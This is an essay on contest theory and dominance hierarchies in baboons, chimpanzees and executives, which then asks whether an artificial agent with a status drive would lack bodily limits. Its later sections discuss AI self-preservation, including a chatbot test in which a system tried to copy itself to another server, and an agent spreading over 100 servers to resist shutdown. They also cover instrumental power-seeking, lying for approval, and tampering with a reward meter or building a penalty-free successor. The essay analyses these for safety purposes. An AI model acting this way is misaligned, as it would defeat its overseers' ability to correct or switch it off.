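High rank burdens a male baboon partly because he has a body and partly because he has rivals. He would age and catch parasites even without rivals, and wounds require both a rival and a body. But the time he spends watching other males depends only on having rivals. Even if he felt neither fear nor fatigue, he would still have to guard fertile females, because other males would otherwise mate with them. A contestant without a body would also lose time to watching its rivals.

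Economists and biologists have modeled how much contestants can lose by having rivals. Their models apply to any contestants who want the same thing and cannot recover the effort they spend pursuing it.

### Tullock's contest

The economist Gordon Tullock studied rent-seeking, or spending effort to obtain a privilege rather than to produce something. Corchón's *The theory of contests* applies Tullock's 1980 model to election advertising, lawsuits, lobbying and war.

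Two contestants want a prize worth *V*. They make efforts *e*₁ and *e*₂, and each wins with a probability equal to its share of the total effort, so a contestant who supplies three-quarters of the effort wins three times in four. A unit of effort costs the first contestant *c*₁ and the second *c*₂, whether they win or lose. The first contestant's expected gain is:

*V* × *e*₁/(*e*₁ + *e*₂) − *c*₁*e*₁

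It should raise its effort until one more unit adds only as much to its expected prize as the unit costs. The same goes for the second contestant. At the equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its own effort alone, both of these equations hold:

*Ve*₂/(*e*₁ + *e*₂)² = *c*₁

*Ve*₁/(*e*₁ + *e*₂)² = *c*₂

Dividing one equation by the other gives *c*₁*e*₁ = *c*₂*e*₂, so both contestants spend the same amount. The one with the lower unit cost gets more effort for its money, and its chance of winning is higher. For the first contestant that chance is:

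*p*₁ = *c*₂/(*c*₁ + *c*₂)

Adding the two equations gives a total effort of *V*/(*c*₁ + *c*₂). The first contestant supplies a share *p*₁ of this at *c*₁ a unit, so it spends:

*c*₁*e*₁ = *Vc*₁*c*₂/(*c*₁ + *c*₂)²

This equals *V* multiplied by the two contestants' chances of winning. The product is largest when the chances are equal, so closely matched rivals spend the most.

### Cheap effort and superior effort

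In the table, the first contestant holds a position and the second challenges for it.

| Holder's unit cost | Challenger's unit cost | Holder's chance of keeping the position | Spending by each, as a share of *V* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 91% | 8.3% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 99% | 1.0% |

When both contestants have the same unit cost of effort, each spends a quarter of *V*, however low that cost is. If the unit cost falls to a hundredth of its level for both, each makes a hundred times as much effort and their chances stay the same. Skaperdas, Vaidya and Jia explain how contests differ from ordinary production. Cheaper fertiliser lets two farmers both grow more wheat, but in a contest one side's effort reduces the other side's chance of success.

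If a drug made effort almost painless for every male in a baboon group, the males would fight and guard females far more than before, and the alpha would be no safer. If only the alpha took the drug, he would keep his position 99% of the time, and the burden of defending it would equal about 1% of its value to him. Once his challenger took the drug too, that burden would rise about 25-fold, even though each unit of effort was no harder for the alpha than before. The burden of defending a position therefore nearly disappears when effort is much easier for the holder than for his rivals, but not when it becomes easier for all of them.

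A holder can also have an advantage because its effort is more effective. If each unit of the holder's effort has nine times the effect of the challenger's, and their unit costs are equal, Corchón's formulas imply that the holder has a 90% chance of winning and each side spends 9% of *V*. A holder with a large enough advantage can do better in a contest than in a peaceful coin toss. With equal prizes, this happens once the rival's unit cost is more than about 2.4 times the holder's.

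Some of the evidence on real hierarchies fits the model. American laws against hostile takeovers made it harder for rivals to remove chief executives, and the executives these laws protected bargained less hard over wages and lived longer. The Taï chimpanzees fit less well. The model predicts the most effort in unstable periods, when their ranks were most open to challenge, but the males were less aggressive then. They may have put their effort into watching one another instead.

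The model also sets no limit on a contestant's effort. In an invented example, a position is worth 100 units a month, and each of two rivals uses up 0.01 units per hour of guarding. At equilibrium each would guard for 2,500 hours a month, but a 30-day month has only 720. Both would therefore guard all the time and use up 7.2 units each instead of 25. If both needed eight hours of sleep a night, they would use up only 4.8 each. A bodily need that all the rivals share can thus reduce what each uses up in defending a position, because it stops them from outdoing one another.

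Luck also reduces spending. Corchón describes a version in which a number between 0 and 1 sets how strongly effort influences the result. Two equal contestants each spend that number times a quarter of *V*, so they spend nothing if the winner is chosen purely by chance. *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (2026) shows that contests made up of several battles have no equilibrium in which each side makes a fixed effort if effort is decisive enough and one side's costs are much higher than the other's.

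### More than one rival

With *n* equal contestants, total spending is (*n* − 1)/*n* of the prize. Two contestants together spend half of it and ten spend 90%, although each spends less as the number grows. Cornes and Hartley (2001) find that total spending in large contests approaches the full value of the prize even if the contestants differ, as long as effort has diminishing returns and the first units of effort are not infinitely productive.

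Weak rivals may not compete at all. If two contestants have a unit cost of 0.01 and a third has a unit cost of 1, the third makes no effort, and the other two spend a quarter of *V* each, as if it were not there. But *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests*, which uses Tullock's model to study people competing for paid online tasks, notes that at least two contestants always remain active. So the cost of defence in this model never falls quite to zero, however superior the holder is.

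The number of rivals also depends on what they could gain elsewhere. If contestants are equal and free to enter, Corchón's formula implies that they join until each expects to gain no more from competing than from its best alternative. With a prize of 100 and an alternative worth 4, five compete. If the alternative is worth 1, ten compete, and their total spending rises from 80 to 90.

### The war of attrition

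Contestants in Tullock's model choose their efforts in advance, whereas in a war of attrition they display or wait until one gives up, and both lose more the longer the contest lasts. Maynard Smith and Price (1973) introduced the war of attrition in *The Logic of Animal Conflict* for animals that cannot seriously injure each other.

No fixed waiting time is stable. If every animal waited ten minutes, one that waited eleven would always win. If they all waited so long that the contest cost more than the prize, one that left at once would do better. Waiting times therefore have to vary unpredictably. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, shows that the stable pattern for a prize worth *v* is:

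*p*(*x*) = (1/*v*)*e*^(−*x*/*v*)

Here *p*(*x*) is the probability density of giving up when the cost has reached *x*, and *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. Under this rule, an opponent who is still present has a 1/*v* chance of leaving for each further unit of cost. Waiting through one more unit therefore brings a 1/*v* chance of winning *v*, so the expected gain equals the added cost. Each contestant incurs an average cost of *v*/2 and wins half the time, so neither expects a net gain. Their combined costs average the full value of the prize, twice what two equal contestants spend in Tullock's model. If waiting became less costly per unit of time for both, they would wait longer.

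Maynard Smith applies this model to two animals competing over their places in a hierarchy. The winner gains the extra reproductive success that comes with the higher place, but a long contest uses energy and may be risky. He cites a study of Siamese fighting fish whose results match two of the model's predictions. The fish's contests varied greatly in length, and the eventual winner and loser behaved alike until near the end.

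The contestants could avoid this cost by agreeing on who should give way. Maynard Smith shows that a rule such as "the first to arrive keeps it" can be stable even if arriving first makes an animal no better at fighting. He describes an experiment in which the primatologist Hans Kummer left a male hamadryas baboon with an unfamiliar female for 15 minutes while another male watched. The second male did not challenge the first when Kummer let him in. When the two males later swapped roles with another female, the newcomer again held back.

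Each of those males benefited from the rule once. A rule that low-ranking males must always give way would be harder to sustain, because a male who never gains from it has little reason to follow it unless he would probably lose a fight anyway. The theory also does not determine which side bears the losses, since Nalebuff and Riley (1985) show that the war of attrition has a continuum of equilibria in which the two sides behave differently.

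### The hawk-dove game

In the hawk-dove game, a contestant can escalate to a dangerous fight (hawk) or only display and retreat if attacked (dove). A hawk takes the prize *V* from a dove, and two doves each get half of it on average. When two hawks meet, one wins *V* and the other suffers an injury that costs *C*. If a share *h* of the population plays hawk, the average results are:

hawk: *h*(*V* − *C*)/2 + (1 − *h*)*V*

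dove: (1 − *h*)*V*/2

Hawks and doves do equally well when the share of hawks, *h*, equals *V*/*C*, where *V* is the value of the prize and *C* is the harm from an injury. Hawks become more common below that share and less common above it. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) likewise concluded in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* that evenly matched contestants are likely to end up with a mixture of strategies. If *C* is no greater than *V*, everyone escalates. The table uses a *V* of 60.

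| Cost of an injury | Contestants who escalate | Average injury cost per contest |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 10% | 6 |
| 100 | 60% | 36 |
| 60 | 100% | 60 |
| 30 | 100% | 30 |
| 0 | 100% | 0 |

Making injuries less harmful can therefore increase the total harm, because contestants fight more often. The harm starts to fall only when everyone is already escalating. The game counts only the harm from injuries, but two hawks who cannot hurt each other still have to settle who wins. If the one who holds out longer wins, they are in a war of attrition and lose time instead.

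Lost time can discourage fighting. Krivan and Cressman (2022) replaced the injury in the hawk-dove game with time spent fighting and recovering. Depending on how long these took, the outcomes included a population of only hawks and a mix of hawks and doves.

Maynard Smith and Price had tested a wider range of strategies by computer, simulating 2,000 contests for each pairing. An animal gained 60 points for a win and lost 100 for a serious injury, and each dangerous move had a 10% chance of injuring the opponent. Animals that always fought dangerously lost 19.5 points on average when they met one another. A population of "retaliators", which fought dangerously only if their opponent did so first, averaged 29 points, and no other strategy did better against them.

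Two changes made all-out fighting stable. One raised the chance of injury from a single dangerous move to 90%, which rewarded whoever struck first. The other made retreating as harmful as an injury. Danger restrains fighting only if a contestant can escape it by retreating, and an alpha who risks death or expulsion when he is deposed may likewise have little to gain from giving way.

### What the models leave out

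Contestants in the basic models act alone, but male chimpanzees can overthrow an alpha together. Corchón analyses contests between groups whose members each decide how much effort to contribute. If each extra unit of effort costs a member more than the last, and every member of the winning side enjoys the full prize, the larger group makes more effort in total but less per member. An alpha facing an alliance may therefore have to work harder than any of his challengers. But only one of the allies can become alpha, and when members have to divide the prize, the smaller side may make more effort, unless costs rise too steeply.

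The models also leave out reputation. Maynard Smith and Price assume that animals remember nothing of earlier contests, but a dominance hierarchy depends on rivals remembering who won. An established male baboon can often keep his position with a look, so a decisive victory may save him many later fights. The models would then overstate the cost of holding a position for a long time. They could also understate the cost of winning it, since animals may fight harder when they stand to gain a reputation as well.

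Bluffing can make a position easier to defend for a while. Maynard Smith and Price suggest that animals may gain by feigning uncontrollable rage, because the best response to an opponent who will fight to the end is to retreat. If too many animals bluff, however, their rivals gain by challenging them. A signal that cannot be faked stays effective for longer. Male elephants, for example, periodically enter musth, a state of heightened aggression in which a dark fluid runs down the face, and others avoid them.

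Some contests damage the prize, as when two heirs ruin a kingdom by fighting over it. In *Asymmetric all-pay auctions with spillovers*, Betto and Thomas study contests in which the contestants' efforts change what the winner receives. A contestant who has higher costs and values the prize less sometimes ends up better off than the rival. An advantage over rivals therefore protects a contestant less reliably than in Tullock's model.

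A status drive can also make winning rewarding in itself. Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues (2013) review contests between players who value the prize differently, and the same approach can represent such a drive. Suppose that a position brings 100 units of food or money and that each unit of effort uses up one of those units for either contestant. Without the drive, each contestant spends 25 units and has an average net gain of 25. If one contestant values winning itself at another 100 units, it wins two-thirds of the time and spends 44. Its average net material gain falls to 22, and its rival's falls to 11.

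If both value winning itself at 200, each spends 75 competing for a position that brings it 50 on average. Each loses an average of 25 in material terms, but neither has a reason to stop, because each counts winning as part of the prize and by that measure expects to gain 75.

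## Whether an artificial agent would lack these limits

A program has no flesh to wound, no sleep to lose and no old age. It might therefore seem that an artificial agent with a human-like status drive would pursue rank without the limits that hold people back. The argument has three premises:

1. Bodily costs limit how much status people seek, or how long they hold it.
2. Those costs come from the body and not from the status drive.
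3. A designer could give an artificial agent the drive without the body.

If all three are true, the agent would lack the limits a body sets. Other things could still restrain it, such as rivals, a shortage of computing power or the people who can switch it off.

### How far the body holds people back

Some bodily limits are beyond dispute. Old age would eventually end any reign, even if the ruler wanted to stay. Everyone also has to sleep. The leaders in Sherman's study slept less than other people, but they still slept for almost seven hours a night.

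It is much less clear that the harms of high rank make people seek less status. Cortisol seems to restrain status-seeking very little, and people in high positions often have lower cortisol than others. An industry crisis shortened chief executives' lives by about a year, but an executive cannot feel that loss while in office.

The body mainly limits how many hours a day, and for how many years, people can pursue status. An artificial agent could escape both limits without wanting status any more than a person does. A politician who works 12 hours a day for 40 years puts in about 175,000 hours. A thousand copies of a program, working together day and night, would put in as many hours in just over a week.

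A designer who copied the human drive for high rank into an artificial agent would also copy any moderation that natural selection had given that drive. But that moderation might not be enough for an agent that felt no fear or fatigue.

### Fear, fatigue and reward

A wound is damage to the body, and pain is a signal the brain produces in response, though either can occur without the other. A designer cannot wound a program but could give it something that works like pain. In reinforcement learning, a program receives a number called a reward after its actions and learns to act in ways that increase it. The designer can lower the reward after any event the program detects, including a lost contest or a long spell of effort.

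In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, describes a group of cells in the hypothalamus that respond when an animal is undernourished. They make it feel hungry, reward it for getting food, and reduce its fertility, growth and sensitivity to pain. The reduced sensitivity to pain suggests that one bodily limit can weaken another, since a hungry animal might keep fighting through an injury that would stop a well-fed one. A designer could give an artificial agent the hunger and the reward for food without giving it a stomach.

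Designers would need to copy even less from animals to give an agent a fear of defeat, because an agent that values its rank already has something to lose. Suppose an agent in second place receives 10 units of reward a day. First place would bring 15, but a failed challenge would leave it with nothing. If it plans ahead, it can work out, without a racing heart, that it should challenge only when its chance of winning is above two-thirds, since 15 × 2/3 = 10. The same reasoning would make the agent in first place defend its position hard, so fear of defeat can increase effort as well as reduce it.

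Fatigue depends more on the body. An agent that works as well in its hundredth hour as in its first does not become exhausted, so fatigue would have nothing to signal. A designer could still reduce the agent's reward for continued effort, but that limit would be separate from the status drive.

Only some of these limits come from the body. Wounds, ageing and the need for sleep are bodily, but any agent that valued rank and could plan would avoid some challenges because it might lose rank.

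### What a designer would copy

A designer who wanted to copy the human status drive would first have to know what it is. Byrnes doubts that people have an innate drive for status as such. He divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, builds knowledge from experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, follows rules set by the genes and supplies rewards.

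Knowledge of status belongs to the learning subsystem. A child has to discover that a head teacher outranks a teacher. The genes cannot specify in advance which brain cells will come to represent "head teacher", so they cannot connect those cells to a reward. An essay in Asterisk gives the example of a scientist who feels ashamed after making a mistake in front of a colleague he admires, although his steering subsystem has no concept of a scientist, respect or status.

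Byrnes (2024) proposes a way for simpler circuits to produce status-seeking in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*. It has four steps:

1. The brainstem detects another person from simple cues, such as a face, a voice or eye contact.
2. For a fraction of a second, the brain stops attending to signals from its own body.
3. Any feeling that the cortex represents at that moment is likely to be one that the other person seems to have.
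4. If the other person counts as a friend, their pleasure is rewarding and their displeasure is unpleasant.

Someone who makes eye contact with you is usually thinking about you. The circuit therefore rewards you most reliably when people are pleased with you, and you come to want their admiration. Byrnes suggests that a parallel circuit rewards signs that others are afraid or submissive. In his account, the drive to feel liked or admired leads people to seek prestige, and the drive to feel feared leads them to seek dominance. *Dominance in Humans*, by Zeng, Cheng and Henrich, also treats the two as separate routes to status.

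Byrnes calls these circuits speculative, and nobody has yet identified the cells that would mark someone as a friend or an enemy. He bases his claim that the desire for admiration is innate partly on everyday observation. Small children crave admiration before it brings them any obvious advantage. Byrnes would be more pleased to learn that Tom Hanks secretly thought highly of him than that an obscure official did, even if the official could do more for his career.

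*Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* takes the opposite view, concluding that evolution can make an abstract concept a long-term goal. People plan for decades to become prestigious in careers that did not exist when the drive for status evolved, and the signs of status range from money to military success. People also compete for reputation on internet forums where they never see one another's faces.

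Byrnes replied that the reward starts with face-to-face encounters and then spreads to similar situations, including online ones. Another reader had learned that being groomed is a mark of status in some primates, but learning this did not make the reader want to be groomed. The example favours Byrnes because it suggests that people want what human instincts make rewarding, and that "status" may be the name for what they end up pursuing.

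Unlike genes, a programmer could calculate an Elo rating for an agent, as Muller and colleagues did for chimpanzees, and use it as the reward. An agent with a simple drive for rank is therefore easy to build, but the drive would not be human-like, because the agent's reward would be the same whether or not anyone admired it or knew its rating.

### How the human drive uses the body

A human-like drive would be harder to separate from the body. In Byrnes's model, the reward for being admired grows with physiological arousal, the state of alertness that widens the pupils and makes the skin sweat. Talking to a boss causes more arousal than talking to a neighbour because more depends on it, so the boss's approval is more rewarding. A tall stranger may also cause arousal because he could win a fight.

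Arousal can make people seek more status. Byrnes expects that if a friend admired him whatever he did, their meetings would feel less important and the friend's praise would become less rewarding. He would then look for someone more impressive to please. Arousal can also make people seek less status, because too much arousal is unpleasant. Byrnes suggests that some autistic people avoid eye contact for this reason, and that this may leave them with a weaker drive to feel admired.

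A designer who copied the drive without arousal would therefore remove both effects. The agent might never find attention overwhelming, but it might also be content with one devoted admirer. If Byrnes is right, such agents could seek more or less status than a person does, depending on what their designers used in place of arousal.

The drive may also lack a direct aversion to high positions, which would leave a designer none to copy. In *Social status part 2/2*, Byrnes guesses that nobody innately dislikes leading itself. People who avoid it may dislike what tends to follow from it.

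### Whether machines would have the drive at all

A designer could install a status drive in an artificial agent, but might not. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the computer scientist Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argue that people confuse intelligence with a drive for dominance. Human intelligence, unlike artificial intelligence, evolved in animals that had to survive and compete. "In AI, intelligence and survival are decoupled", they write (quoted in *The Selfish Machine*), so people can choose the goals that AI serves.

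The psychologist Steven Pinker makes much the same argument in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). HumanProgress also warns against projecting selfishness and aggression, which are products of natural selection, onto machines that did not evolve.

LeCun and Zador also connect dominance-seeking with testosterone, according to Turing Post's *Tony Zador and Yann LeCun on possibility of AI enslaving the world*. The evidence for this in chimpanzees and baboons is mixed. In any case, the hormone is only one way to produce the behaviour, and a program could seek rank without it.

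They argue more convincingly that a machine will not develop a status drive merely because it is intelligent. Byrnes would agree, and he does not want designers to include status-seeking among the human social instincts they give to machines. But he would keep something like the reward for approval, because in people it also supports honesty, pride and respect for others' wishes.

Keeping that reward could bring status-seeking back. Byrnes expects that an agent trained to win a particular person's approval would learn to seem honest more easily than to be honest, because the person reacts to how it seems. It might then lie and cheat for approval. He imagines such an agent, if very powerful, manipulating people into adoring it and altering their brains so that they could adore it more. This danger comes mainly from the agent's power over its audience, and its lack of a body contributes little.

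An artificial agent could also acquire a status drive through selection. According to *The Selfish Machine*, LeCun and Zador's argument leaves this question open, since artificial systems might evolve too. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels have warned that evolvable AI could be dangerous well before it reaches human-level intelligence, as Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) reports.

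Developers who choose which systems to copy can favour obedient ones, as dog breeders favour tame puppies. But if systems copy themselves and compete for computers, a drive that wins more computers will spread. In male baboons, a stronger drive to compete brings extra offspring, but extra deaths can offset them. Among programs that do not die from competing, less would limit the spread of such a drive. The absence of a body would therefore matter more over many generations than in any single agent.

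### Power without a status drive

An agent could seek a powerful position even if it did not care about status. Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) and Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) argue that agents with very different goals would find some of the same things useful. An agent whose only goal is to cure a disease can do more research with more money and computers, and it can do none if somebody switches it off. It therefore has a reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, even though nobody gave it either aim.

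Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made the same argument to Quanta Magazine for *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026). He said that an intelligent agent that can set its own subgoals will realise it has to survive to achieve the goals people gave it. He had earlier described a test of a chatbot and concluded, "They want to survive like we do."

The test is weak evidence for that conclusion. The chatbot's instructions were to pursue one goal at all costs because nothing else mattered, and the material it received described how it might copy itself to another server. The test therefore shows at most that a system may try to preserve itself when its instructions make survival useful. It concerned survival rather than rank, so it is not evidence of a status drive.

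The two motives should lead to different behaviour. An agent that wants to be admired needs people to know about its achievements, while one that wants power only as a means may do better if nobody notices its power. The motives also differ in when an agent would stop seeking more. An agent that needs 1,000 hours of computing to check a proof has no use for another million. But if its goal has no natural end, such as preventing as much disease as possible, more power may always help a little.

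Researchers could test whether an agent values rank itself or only what rank brings by offering it a higher place on a leaderboard that carried no money, computing power or influence. An agent that gave up progress on its task for the higher place would appear to value rank itself. If it did so only when others could see the leaderboard, it would appear to value their opinion. The instructions would have to avoid hinting that rank mattered, because a language model trained on human writing might then imitate an ambitious person.

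LeCun and Zador are right that people can choose a machine's goals, but this does not answer Omohundro and Bostrom's argument that power can be useful even for harmless goals. A person who seeks power as a means to a goal may have to give up decades of life for it, and might reasonably decide that the goal is not worth the loss. An agent that has no body and loses only computing time has less reason to decide this.

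### Computing power, attention and shutdown

Computing power and electricity are the closest things an artificial agent has to food. If its supply is fixed, any computing time it uses to defend its position is unavailable for other tasks, so it has a reason to avoid contests that are not worth the time.

The agent's supply of computing may not stay fixed, however. Suppose that defending first place uses 100 hours of computing a day, but the owners give the top-ranked agent 150 extra hours. The agent then gains 50 hours a day from its rank. It can also defend its position on one computer while it works on another, whereas an alpha baboon cannot eat properly while he follows a female. If computing became cheaper, defending first place would not necessarily cost less, because rivals could afford more computing too.

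A male chimpanzee cannot watch every rival when his community splits into parties, but copies of an artificial agent could watch them all at once. This would save the agent much of the time an animal spends on vigilance. If every copy had its own status drive, however, each might want to be first, and the agent would have created new rivals.

Human attention cannot be copied. If a million people each spend an hour a day listening to an agent, it receives a million hours a day, and other agents may want those same hours. This scarcity limits how much human admiration an agent can get but not how much it seeks, and it could make agents compete harder.

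An agent might avoid that competition by finding a substitute for human admiration. Byrnes describes how newly hatched geese learn to follow whatever prominent object they see at the right age, even if it is a boot or a box instead of their mother. An agent that recognised approval by equally crude cues might be satisfied with simulated faces that always smiled. It would then have little reason to seek rank among real people, although it might resist anyone who tried to turn the faces off.

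Shutdown is the closest thing to death for an artificial agent. It can remove the agent from its position, and an agent that expects its operators to shut it down for overreaching has a reason to restrain itself. But if Hinton is right, the same threat also gives the agent a reason to seek enough power to prevent a shutdown.

An agent with many copies of itself would be less threatened by removal. Byrnes imagines an AI system running on 100 servers, with a separate bank account and source of income for each. Shutting down one server would remove 1% of it. If the operators had a 90% chance of finding each copy, independently of the others, their chance of finding all 100 would be about 1 in 38,000 (0.9¹⁰⁰). The real chance would be higher, because a single clue could reveal many copies, but the agent would still be harder to remove than a king.

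Other people's power is a further limit, and it has little to do with the agent's own body. Byrnes considers whether people behave honestly partly because they might get caught. An agent powerful enough to remove that risk would lose the restraint, as might a human dictator with an ordinary body. Pride may be a more durable restraint. Byrnes notices that he worries about lying even when the other person would hardly mind, which suggests that he cares about being honest and not only about getting caught. He thinks such motives can survive great differences in power, but only in an agent with the right combination of drives.

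### Building in a cost

A designer could try to build a bodily limit into an artificial agent that lacks one. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin (2014) describe a possible method in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*. They set out to explain how animals learn to keep their bodies in balance. The body has a set point, or preferred level, for quantities such as blood sugar and temperature. An action is rewarding if it brings the body closer to its set points and punishing if it moves the body further away.

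For a single quantity, such as stored energy, let *s* be the set point and *h* the present level. One version of the theory measures how far the agent is from balance by squaring the distance:

*D* = (*s* − *h*)²

The reward for an action is the fall in *D*:

reward = *D* before the action − *D* after it

Suppose that the agent is *d* units below its set point and spends another *k* units. Its reward is:

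*d*² − (*d* + *k*)² = −(2*dk* + *k*²)

The further the agent is below its set point, the more each unit of spending costs it.

| Deficit before spending | Deficit after spending 2 units | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | 8 |
| 5 | 7 | 24 |
| 10 | 12 | 44 |

If *D* were the plain distance instead of its square, using two units would always raise *D* by 2. Squaring the distance makes *D* behave more like hunger, which matters little after a missed snack and a great deal after several days without food.

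A designer could combine this penalty with a reward for rank. In an invented example, an agent starts with an energy deficit of 1, and each contest uses 2 units of energy and brings a status reward of 20. If the agent considers only the immediate result, it enters the first two contests, because their penalties of 8 and 16 are smaller than the reward. A third would bring a penalty of 24, so it stops to recharge. With a status reward of 50, it would enter six contests before stopping. The penalty therefore limits the agent less when the designer rewards status more strongly.

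The loss is also temporary. An agent that spends 2 units from a deficit of 1 loses 8 in reward, but when it regains those units, its deficit falls from 3 back to 1 and it receives a reward of 8, so it loses nothing over the whole cycle. It does have a net loss if it values later rewards less, as agents in reinforcement learning usually do. If a reward loses 10% of its value with each hour of delay, recharging after one hour returns 7.2 of the 8, while recharging after ten hours returns only 2.8. The net loss then comes mainly from staying depleted. Keramati and Gutkin show that, with such discounting, the behaviour that earns the most reward also keeps the agent closest to its set point over time.

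A penalty that builds up when an artificial agent competes without rest would discourage it from exhausting itself, but not from competing often with rests in between. The difference resembles that between a rise in glucocorticoids that lasts for months and a brief one.

### Ways around a built-in cost

An agent could avoid the penalty most directly by acquiring more energy, because the penalty in the formula depends on the energy shortage, not on the contest that caused it. With a large enough supply, the agent could recharge during every contest and never fall far below its set point. If high rank brought more energy, the penalty would give the agent another reason to seek high rank.

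The formula also penalizes an agent for having too much energy, because it squares the distance from the set point in either direction. But the penalty applies only to the energy store that the designer measures. The agent could keep its battery at the set point while controlling a power station, just as a person can stop eating when full and still own a supermarket.

An agent might also reduce or avoid the penalty by adjusting the meter so that the battery always appeared full, lowering the set point, or building a successor without the penalty. Whether it would do so depends on how it evaluates its plans. If it seeks the highest future reward signal, a false reading works as well as a full battery, but if it values the full battery itself, a false reading would hinder it. Omohundro argues that most agents would protect their goals from change, because an agent with different goals would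 do less to achieve the present ones. By that reasoning, an agent that valued the energy limit would keep it, but one that saw it as an obstacle to rank would have a reason to remove it.

Penalising effort may also fail to prevent harm. Winning over a rival's supporters with a lie might take less energy than outperforming the rival, so the penalty could push an agent towards dishonesty. When their status is threatened, humans sometimes sabotage colleagues, which need not take much effort. A designer who wanted to prevent sabotage would have to penalise it directly.

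Competition would also put a developer who added the penalty alone at a disadvantage. In Tullock's contest, an agent that gives up twice as much as its rival for each unit of effort wins only one time in three. If every developer added the penalty, their agents would keep roughly their old chances of winning, and a shared limit on the agents' hours could reduce what each used up.

### Limiting the drive itself

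A designer could apply the set point to status instead of energy. An agent designed to prefer tenth place among 20 would gain nothing by rising further, and under the squared formula it would lose reward by becoming first. The brain seems to regulate hunger in a somewhat similar way. In a comment on *Social drives 2*, Byrnes describes a group of cells active when an animal is hungry and a neighbouring group active when it is full, each inhibiting the other. He does not describe an equivalent of fullness for status.

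This approach can fail because others can take a rank away. An agent that wanted to be certain of keeping tenth place might weaken the agents below it or try to control how the ranking worked. The designer would need to limit how high the agent wanted to rise and also how certain it wanted to be of keeping its rank.

It would be simpler to weaken the status drive or leave it out. Byrnes points out that people's innate drives differ in strength, and that programmers could in principle adjust the strength of each drive in a machine. But an agent with a weak status drive, or none, could still seek power as a means to other goals.

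William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley's *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes training AI systems to prefer a modest but certain gain to a gamble on a very large one, which might restrain both motives. Suppose an agent values *x* units of money or influence at 1 − *e*^(−*x*/100), so that each further unit adds less than the one before. It values a guaranteed 300 units at 0.95, and a 90% chance of a million units, with nothing if the gamble fails, at 0.90. The agent would therefore take the 300 units rather than gamble on reaching the top position.

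Byrnes objects that the offer works only while people control what the agent can get. An agent confined to its owner's computers may depend on the 300 units, but one with many sources of income elsewhere would have no particular reason to care about them. If taking power carried little risk, such an agent's dislike of risk would no longer restrain it.
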